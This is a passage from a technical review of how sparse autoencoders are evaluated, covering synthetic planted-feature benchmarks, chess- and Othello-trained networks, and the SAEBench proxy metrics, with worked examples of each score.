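The benchmark's main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite the name, it is an average of cosine similarities:

MCC = (sum of |cosine similarity| over the matched pairs) ÷ min(*L*, *N*)

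*L* is the number of latents and *N* the number of planted features. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairs, using each latent and feature at most once. In this hypothetical example, an SAE has three latents for three planted features:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Feature B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Feature C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Feature A is closest to latent 1, but pairing them leaves latent 2 for feature B and gives an MCC of (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. The best pairing matches A to latent 2 and B to latent 1, for an MCC of (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 0.73. Matching every feature to its nearest latent would give 0.77, because A and B could both match latent 1.

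Removing latent 2 leaves two latents, so the formula averages over two pairs. The best pairs are A with latent 1 and C with latent 3, which raises the MCC to 0.85, although the SAE no longer has a separate latent for B. MCC therefore does not penalize a narrow SAE for the features it leaves out. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assigns its 4,096-latent "perfect oracle" an MCC of 1, even though the oracle contains only a quarter of the planted features.

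The benchmark also scores latents as detectors. It matches each latent to the planted feature with the nearest direction, computes an F1 score by comparing the examples in which the two are active, and averages the scores over the latents. Two latents can match the same feature, so the benchmark separately reports how many distinct features the latents match.

### Good features and good reconstruction

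Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs:

- A standard SAE adds a penalty on the total activity of its latents.
- BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of examples, so the tester sets the average number per example (the L0).
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and ignores readings below it.
- Matryoshka, named after the nested dolls, must reconstruct each example with all 4,096 latents, and also with only the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048.
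- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time. It subtracts each latent's contribution before it looks for the next.

The benchmark's documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives these results for an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features are active in an average example:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 78% |
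| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 80% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 84% |

Someone who chose by reconstruction would pick Matching Pursuit, whose latents are the worst detectors. Reducing the L0 from 25 to 20 raises the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU to 0.82 and lowers Matryoshka's to 0.86. BatchTopK then has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka, 0.753 against 0.746. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's drop at low L0 to latents that almost never activate.

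They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels, for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for a linear rule to detect those features. An SAE has to find the features without labels, so some gap between its performance and the probes' is unsurprising, but missing information cannot explain that gap.

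Matryoshka's lead makes sense in data whose features form trees. An ordinary SAE benefits from mixing "dog" into its "golden retriever" latent because it can then leave the "dog" latent off for golden retrievers. Matryoshka's first 128 latents have to reconstruct the example without the more specific ones, which favors keeping the "dog" latent active for every dog. This requirement makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate. It also suits this generator well, because parents in the trees are always at least as common as their children.

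Matching Pursuit benefits from superposition noise, the accidental overlap between unrelated features. Suppose an example contains a feature of strength 5 for which the SAE has no latent. An unrelated latent may have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with that feature. Activating the latent with strength 1 lowers the squared error from 25 to 24, so reconstruction improves, but the latent now indicates a feature that is absent. Matching Pursuit is good at finding such latents because it subtracts each chosen latent's contribution and then searches what remains.

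Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this explanation by varying the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, the other designs reproduced less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit reproduced more but its F1 and MCC fell. Researchers can't run this experiment on a language model because they can't set the overlap or check the latents against true features.

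The overall pattern also held when the correlations, firing rates and depth of the trees were changed. But when the strength of each feature varied widely between examples, the standard design had the best MCC, and the researchers do not know why.

### A more crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues used a generator with no trees or correlations, but it packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, exactly matching the planted data.

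When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which allows exactly 20 active latents in each example, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit was often wrong for individual examples, since the true number of active features varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

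The three weaker designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, in data where feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 examples to 1 in 316,000. This range helps explain the gap between the two scores. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, and the most common 8% account for about 55% of all the activity in the data. If the 43% that TopK recovered were the most common features, they account for nearly 99% of the activity. A user interested in rare features would care about the share of features recovered, while one who wants to explain typical examples would care about the share of activity those features account for.

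The crowding raises the question of whether anyone could decode these activations, even with the true dictionary in hand. The simplest decoder measures how far the activation points along each known direction and keeps the strongest readings. Every active feature adds interference to the readings of all the others:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
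| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Average number active | 20 | 34 |
| Typical strength ÷ typical interference | about 2.2 | about 4.5 |
| Dimensions needed by a better decoder | about 117 | about 250 |

At a ratio of 2.2, only about 7 of the 20 strongest readings would belong to active features, because each of the thousands of inactive features has some chance of a high reading. In SynthSAEBench, more than 80% of the 34 strongest readings would belong to active features.

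The better decoder in the last row looks for the positive feature strengths that reproduce the activation exactly and have the smallest total. A standard formula from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies such problems, gives the number of dimensions this method needs when directions are random. In 100 dimensions, the method can usually handle about 16 active features, and only about a fifth of the examples have so few. An exhaustive search would have to check about 5 × 10⁵¹ sets, though in principle it would find the right answer, because the data have no noise and two different sets of 20 random directions will not produce the same sum.

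Korznikov and colleagues' data are therefore very hard to decode example by example. This does not explain why the three designs failed on equally common features, because their score depends only on the directions they learned, and TopK learned nearly all of the planted directions from the same data.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using the training settings from their own experiment. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of their five designs, which did not include plain TopK. The ranking therefore depends on more than the planted data, but it is unclear whether it changed because Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings or because they used a different score, based on the nearest latent.

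### Random baselines on real models

Real language models have no known features to compare against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when it cannot learn properly. In one baseline, each latent's direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE with this restriction scored 0.88 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model's answers, while a fully trained one scored 0.90 and 0.72.

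The restriction is fairly loose. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows at most about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68 under that limit. "Matching" also overstates some of the results, since the fully trained SAEs reproduced significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and baselines, and were significantly better at editing in 20. The baselines show that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but they don't show that it has failed to find them.

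Korznikov and colleagues found that restricted versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained version on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simplified data. That may be true, but it does not follow from these scores. If the scores barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, they would be similar whether or not TopK had recovered the real features.

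### The claim that failure carries over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test and say that designs that fail it have "little hope" on real language models. That inference holds only if the test is no harder than working with real models.

SynthSAEBench concedes that the number of features in a real model is unknown, as are their overlap, correlations and nesting. The benchmark may be too hard because its features overlap too much. The paper estimates that their average closest-neighbour similarity, 0.15, is what a billion random features would produce in a model about the size of Gemma 2 2B. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, the average would stay below 0.1 even with ten trillion random features. A design that failed on the benchmark because of interference might therefore do better on a larger model. But these estimates assume that feature directions are random,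 and a real network may place related features close together.

A latent can also point in a mixed direction simply because the SAE has too few latents. Suppose a "dog" latent has to cover four breeds that have no latents of their own, and each dog belongs to one of them. If the breeds are equally common and all strengths are equal, the squared error is smallest when the latent points along "dog" plus a quarter of each breed. Its similarity to the true "dog" direction is only 0.89, even if it activates for exactly the right examples.

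In a follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin measured the effect of this limit by replacing the SAE's activations with the true ones and training only the 4,096 directions. The MCC reached about 0.87, so much of Matryoshka's shortfall from a perfect score comes from the chosen width and the usual squared-error training.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features, so the mixing is part of the problem that designers have to solve. This is a good reason to include narrow SAEs in the benchmark, but the narrowness weakens their conclusion that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, since a wider SAE might recover more without any new design. They also assume one latent for every four features, and nobody knows the real ratio.

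The follow-up shows that a failure on planted data can quickly stop being informative. Chanin gave the benchmark to the AI model Claude and let it run experiments overnight with light guidance. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning and to 0.97, the level of the labelled probes, within another day. The MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The original gap in F1 was therefore not an unavoidable result of learning without labels or using only 4,096 latents.

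One change came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. The SAE makes a first choice of latents, calculates what they leave unexplained, encodes that remainder, and uses 0.3 times the result to correct the choice. A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the planted features less well, much as Matching Pursuit had.

The improved design has not yet worked on language models. The correction seemed to break at the setting that was best for planted data, and at weaker settings Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He estimates that a proper test of one design change could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute. He also suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this set of 16,384 features, and plans to generate several sets with different properties. The lower-bound claim still holds, because it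 does not cover designs that pass, but a pass on SynthSAEBench is so far poor evidence that a design will work on a language model.

The original failures better support a narrower conclusion, that poor SAE results on a language model are not by themselves evidence that its features are non-linear. Defenders of SAEs sometimes attribute such results to non-linear features, but the benchmark shows that SAEs can do badly even when every feature is a linear direction.

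Some features are probably not single directions. A network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. An SAE could cover the circle with seven latents, or with more, and no single direction would be the right answer. If real models contain many such features, they are harder for SAEs than the benchmark is, which supports inferring that an SAE that fails on planted features will also fail on natural ones. A good score on planted directions, however, is weak evidence of how an SAE would handle features like the circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their generator, but note that it is hard to score an SAE on them.

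### The claim that familiar patterns show transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's second claim is that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models. Their evidence is that five patterns which researchers had already seen in real SAEs also appear in the synthetic data:

- Matryoshka has good latents but reconstructs poorly.
- Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but has poor latents.
- SAEs are worse detectors than probes trained with labels.
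- A higher L0 improves recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns would appear with almost any generator. An SAE that activates more latents will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Classifiers trained on labels should beat a method that has none. The patterns for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more specific, as is the near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU, whose published F1 scores differ by less than 0.01 at both L0 settings.

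The researchers also knew all five patterns before they built the benchmark. Chanin writes in the follow-up that they deliberately included known difficulties for SAEs, such as hierarchy and correlation. Matryoshka's designers had hierarchical features in mind, so it was likely to succeed on data with many feature hierarchies. This agreement shows that the generator can reproduce the patterns, which is useful for studying their causes. A prediction made on planted data and then confirmed on language models would be much stronger evidence that results transfer.

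The evidence from language models is also limited, because it comes largely from SAEBench, a set of proxy metrics that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe as noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits these metrics using the same planted features. If a proxy metric favours Matryoshka for reasons unrelated to true features, its agreement with SynthSAEBench would be a coincidence.

The patterns are stable under different generator settings, which is more encouraging because nobody knows which settings are right. But all the variants share a basic design of random directions, trees and sums. Testing them cannot rule out what the researchers call "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that the researchers have not thought to include.

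Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) provide a better example of transfer, although for a simpler question, in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked why some SAEs have many dead latents, which never activate on any input. With identical settings, almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

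Their explanation starts from a latent's reading before training. The reading has a constant part, which depends on the average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If the constant part is negative and large enough, no input can make the latent active. Simon and colleagues measure the risk by γ, the size of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a check on 100,000 inputs, they derived that the share of latents dead for this reason should be

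Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. At γ = 1, the formula predicts 1 dead latent in 100,000. At γ = 15, about the value for AlphaFold3, it predicts 39%. A similar formula covers latents in a TopK SAE that could activate but always lose to stronger ones.

The researchers first generated activations with chosen values of γ, and the death rates rose as predicted. They then measured γ in 454 combinations of real models and layers, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that could never activate and 0.89 for those that TopK excluded. Subtracting the average activation, which should remove the cause, cut the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

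This comparison avoids two of SynthSAEBench's problems. Simon and colleagues could measure γ in a real model, but nobody can measure how many true features such a model has or how they are nested. They could also count dead latents without an answer key or a proxy metric. However, that count limits what the result shows, because a live latent can still point in the wrong direction.

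## Neural networks trained on chess and Othello

A tester who generates activations has to choose how the features combine, and may choose wrongly. A network trained on chess or Othello learns its own way of storing information, and the tester can still find the true board state by replaying the moves.

### The two models

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

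In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The model has eight layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The model could not have achieved this by memorising games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

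The researchers then used probes to test whether the network tracked the board. For each square, a probe used the network's activations to predict whether the square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong for at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. About 53% of squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that correctly identified the occupied squares but picked their colours at random would be wrong about 26% of the time. Probes with an extra non-linear layer were wrong for only 1.7% of squares on the trained network, compared with 25% on the random one.

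In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained similar networks on 16 million chess games between people. The networks read a game one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and predict the next character. The eight-layer version made legal moves 99.6% of the time and won 46% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at level 0. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1% of squares, compared with 75.0% for probes on a random network.

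### An answer key in the wrong terms

Li and colleagues concluded that the Othello network stored the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, linear probes identified up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% before. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same improvement and finds that linear probes work even on a one-layer network.

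| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc on D3 | mine | opponent's |
| White disc on D3 | opponent's | mine |

Suppose the network has a direction for "the disc on D3 is mine". A black disc gives a high reading along it when Black is to move and a low reading when White is. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this reading by a number that represents whose turn it is, and a linear probe can only add the two. A non-linear probe can approximate the multiplication, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels.

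The same mistake would ruin a test of an SAE. Suppose a latent is active exactly when the disc on D3 belongs to the player to move, but the tester grades it as a detector of black discs on D3. If turns and colours are evenly balanced, half of its activations are correct and it detects half of the black discs, so a perfect latent gets an F1 of 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's move, when the discs of the player to move are always white.

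Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, so accuracy about the game is not enough to make labels a good answer key. The rules determine what is on D3, but whether and how the network represents D3 has to be inferred from experiments.

A probe alone only weakly supports that inference, because a network may carry information that it doesn't use. Researchers therefore edit the activations and check whether the predictions change to match. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "opponent's" direction for one square and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 to 0.1. Karvonen picked a piece that the chess network was about to move and subtracted its direction. The share of moves that would be legal without that piece rose from 41% to 90%.

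The networks use the board but may not always need all of it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) counts a square as useful for the next prediction only if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. A network could predict the next move perfectly without representing the other squares, so a tool that finds no latent for one of them has not necessarily missed anything.

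Predicting legal moves also doesn't prove that a network tracks the board consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues of an Othello network trained on championship games. The network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. A network trained on random games did not have this fault. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retests the whole claim with a different method because of weaknesses in the earlier probe studies.

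### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each game, using activations from after the sixth layer, and compared the latents with board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about a position. Chess has 768 of these properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two kinds of disc on 64 squares). For chess, they also listed strategic properties, such as whether the player to move can castle or has a piece in a pin.

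A latent's activation is a number, so they first turn it into a yes-or-no answer. Latent *i* counts as "on" if its activation *z*ᵢ is more than a fraction *t* of its largest value in the data. They try values of *t* from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best result. The first score, coverage, averages the best single latent's F1 over the *n* properties:

coverage = (1/*n*) Σ*g* maxᵢ F1(latent *i*, property *g*)

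The second score, board reconstruction, uses many latents together:

1. On 1,000 games, label each latent with every property that is true at least 95% of the time when the latent is on.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property is true whenever any latent with that label is on.
3. Calculate the F1 of the predicted board in each position, and average over the *N* positions:

reconstruction = (1/*N*) Σ*x* F1(predicted board for *x*, true board for *x*)

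Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high. Suppose one latent is on only when there is a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4, and 30% of the positions with a white knight on f3 also have that pawn. As a detector of the knight, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.3/1.3, or 0.46. Suppose two more latents each detect the knight in a different 30% of those positions, also with a precision of 1. Together the three have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. The SAE's coverage for this property is 0.46, the F1 of a single latent, while reconstruction uses all three.

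Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For the property "the player to move can give check", the best coverage was 0.54, but the best reconstruction was only 0.27. At least one latent detected the property passably well, but few were reliable enough to receive the label.

Someone who wants to read a network one latent at a time needs a high coverage score. A high reconstruction score shows that the latents jointly identify the board, but the reader may have to know dozens of configurations to use them.

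### How much of the board the SAEs recovered

The table shows the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the contents of squares.

| | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

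The random networks show how much an SAE can score from patterns in the move list alone. The gap between the random and trained networks is therefore good evidence that the SAEs found something the networks had learned. The probes outscored the SAEs, as they did on SynthSAEBench, which shows that the activations contain information that is not easy to read from the SAEs' latents.

The exact values are less certain. They are the best results from a large set of SAEs, and the paper's breakdown by property gives lower figures for the contents of chess squares, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring code, point out that it ignores empty squares in Othello, so it scores only 128 properties but divides coverage by 192, which limits the score to 0.667. If the 2024 figures were calculated the same way, rescaling them to a maximum of 1 would raise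 the trained network's 0.52 to 0.78 and the random network's 0.27 to about 0.41.

For strategic properties in chess, the random network is essential for interpreting the results.

| The player to move… | Trained: coverage | Random: coverage | Trained: reconstruction | Random: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
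| can still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.96 for detecting a queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 for random weights. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a latent that reflects only the move number does well. Coverage can also be high because a property is common. A latent that is always on would get an F1 of 0.52 for any property that is true in 35% of positions. The perfect score for check also needs some caution, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, which a latent could detect without any information about the board.

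The starting position creates a similar problem. Early in a chess game most pieces are still where they began, so a tool can predict much of the board from the move number. Karvonen and colleagues therefore exclude pieces on their starting squares from the score. They tested this choice on an SAE trained on activations from after the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 with those pieces excluded and 0.52 with them included.

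Some low SAE scores may be due to the network rather than the SAE. Linear probes reached an F1 of only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, so the network may not represent these concepts linearly, or at all. A tester who grades an SAE on forks without first running a probe could penalize it for missing a concept the network doesn't represent.

### Agreement with proxy metrics

Researchers can also use these scores to check two proxy metrics that they use on language models, L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. If the network's prediction error is 1.0 normally, 3.0 with the activation set to zero and 1.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers (3.0 − 1.2)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 90%.

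An SAE with more active latents usually recovers more loss, but beyond some point the gains become small. The coverage and reconstruction metrics were both highest near that point, which researchers already preferred as a balance between sparsity and accuracy.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the proxy metrics, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Some of the gain in coverage may come from chance matches. Chance is less likely to explain the gain in reconstruction, because latents are labeled on one set of games and then used to predict the board in another.

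Karvonen and colleagues also introduced *p*-annealing, a training method that changes the sparsity penalty during training. The penalty is the sum of *z*ᵢ raised to the power *p*, and *p* falls from 1 to 0.2. At *p* = 1, two latents with activations of 1 incur the same penalty as one latent with an activation of 2. At *p* = 0.2, the penalties are 2 and 1.15, so training more strongly favours using a single latent. On chess, standard SAEs with *p*-annealing had about the same coverage as gated SAEs, which take more compute and decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The gated SAEs recovered more loss in some of these comparisons, so this proxy metric would have favoured them where coverage showed little difference. The same paper introduced the training method and the scores that support it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

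### What the catalogue leaves out

Results on board games apply to language models only if the catalogue of properties resembles what a network stores. The catalogue omits at least two properties found even in these small networks. Nanda and colleagues found a linear direction in the Othello network for whether the last move flipped a disc, and subtracting it changed the network's predictions. Karvonen found that the chess network estimates the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves. Adding a "high skill" direction doubled the eight-layer network's win rate in games that began with 20 random moves.

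Researchers can at least find such omissions in a game by thinking about the rules and the players. Language has nothing like a board from which they could compute even an initial list of properties.

A catalogue can also make a success sound larger or smaller than it was, depending on whether it counts types of feature or individual instances. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported that their dictionaries for an Othello network contained all the types of feature that earlier probes had found. In the same year, Huben and colleagues stated in the title of a report that SAEs find "only 9/180 board state features" in an Othello model. The two results are compatible, because a dictionary with a latent for just one occupied square contains the type "contents of a square" but misses nearly all of its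 instances.

### Dense features

SAEs rely on sparsity, but Othello features are not very sparse. In an average position, about 34 of the 128 board state properties (27%) are true. In chess, at most 32 of 768 (about 4%) are true.

He and colleagues saw this density in their dictionaries. In the later layers of their network, which had 128 dimensions, the L0 was sometimes close to 128. They contrast this with 10 to 20 active latents for a language model layer with 512 dimensions. They attribute most of the difference to Othello itself, but admit that their sparsity penalty was probably too weak. About 75% of the latents in each dictionary never activated.

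Later work suggests that poor training was not the whole reason. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the original Othello network and chose each design's best configuration by coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. The chosen configurations had an average L0 of 219, for vectors of 512 numbers. But scores on two of the four criteria tend to improve as L0 rises, so a user who cared only about readable latents might have chosen sparser SAEs.

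If features in language models are sparser than those in Othello, Othello is the harder test in this respect, and an SAE that fails on it might still work on language. But Othello is much easier in another respect, because an SAE with 8,192 latents has 64 for every square property in Othello and about 11 in chess, whereas SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than there are features. The game tests therefore provide little evidence about which features an SAE drops when it has too few latents to represent them all.

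### Many local rules

It is also unclear whether single squares are the right units. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that many individual neurons in the Othello network followed local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a line of discs along one diagonal.

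To test the rules, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons that matched the first. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where only the first pattern was present, compared with 0.8% where only the second was. The rules therefore describe something the network uses. But in about two thirds of the positions with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

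These findings offer one explanation for the gap between coverage and reconstruction. A latent that matches the pattern "D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine" detects both discs precisely but misses most positions with only one of them. It would therefore have low coverage for each disc and still help to reconstruct the board. If the network computes with such patterns, the latents may be faithful to it, and the catalogue of single squares again lists the wrong features.

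The knight and pawn latent could also be an artefact of the SAE. An SAE can use fewer active latents by giving a common configuration its own latent, even if the network stores each piece separately. Checking the latent against the board cannot show which explanation is right, because both descriptions of the position are true. The evidence about neurons makes the first explanation more plausible but does not establish it, because the SAEs worked on the combined output of several layers, not on individual neurons.

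Singh and colleagues offer their rules as an answer key for testing other tools, and they provide software that finds the neurons for a given pattern. The rules are closer to the network's computation than a list of squares is. They are also less certain, because they are approximations that the researchers inferred from the network, and they leave more than half of the neurons in layer 5 unexplained.

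### From grading latents to using them

The four training methods in the 2024 comparison did not include newer designs such as BatchTopK. Researchers have since used board state properties in other ways. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains SAEs on Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players at different levels. The study uses 29 properties of the position and 64 piece-location indicators to decide when to stop training and which version of each SAE to keep. Its main experiments use a separate set of concepts, so the SAEs are not graded on the same properties used to select them.

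Cao and colleagues compared eight designs, including BatchTopK. With each design's default settings, the L0 ranged from 33 to 1,808, so differences between designs would have largely reflected differences in sparsity. They therefore chose versions with an L0 between 184 and 260. Reconstruction still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the choice of design matters even at similar sparsity.

They then planted rule violations, which a catalogue of squares does not cover, by replacing one move in a game with an illegal one. They measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, and the shift tended to be unusually small around an illegal move. This measure detected illegal moves with an AUC of 0.68 on the network's own activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a gated SAE. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. The gated SAE made violations easier to detect without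 labels, but the measure adds up changes across all 8,192 latents, so it can work even if no single latent represents an illegal move.

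## Using planted structure to check the scores applied to natural models

Although planted data can't be used to evaluate an SAE trained on a language model directly, researchers can use them to test the proxy metrics they apply to such SAEs. A tester trains many SAEs on data with planted features, measures how well each one recovered those features, and then scores the same SAEs with a proxy metric that doesn't use the planted features. If the SAEs with better recovery also get better proxy scores, researchers have some reason to trust the metric on a language model. The chess and Othello tests made this comparison on a small scale for L0 and loss recovered.

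### The scores in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote in their announcement of *SAEBench* that the core challenge was that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is", so they offered eight metrics instead of one. In the full paper of the same name (2025), they applied these metrics to more than 200 SAEs trained on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

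Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept that people have labelled, such as "this text is in French". The tester finds the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between French and other text, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new text. A high score with *k* = 1 means a single latent detects the concept well. SAEBench has 35 of these tasks, drawn from five collections of text.

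Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves another intact. The tester trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but shows it only male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed partly by detecting gender. The tester then sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tries the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieved:

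SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 62% to 74%, and a classifier trained on unbiased examples reaches 92%, the score is 12/30, or 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as accountant, architect and dentist. The tester deletes the latents that matter most for one category and compares the damage:

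TPP = average fall in accuracy for the targeted category − average fall for the other categories

If deleting the "dentist" latents costs the dentist classifier 20 percentage points and the others 3, the result for dentists is 0.17.

Both SCR and TPP require the tester to choose how many latents to delete. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both scores, calls the choice an open problem. It raised the number until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly. A setting chosen this way will separate SAEs, but it won't necessarily rank the better ones higher. The SAEBench paper deletes 20 latents in its main results. It found similar differences between designs for any number from 5 to 50, but not for 500.

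The SAEBench paper also gives an early reason to doubt TPP. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher than SAEs trained on the finished version of that model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the scores are not comparable because the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random model. This is a fair objection to comparing the two models, but it doesn't settle whether TPP ranks SAEs correctly within one model.

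### A test with an oracle and unreachable features

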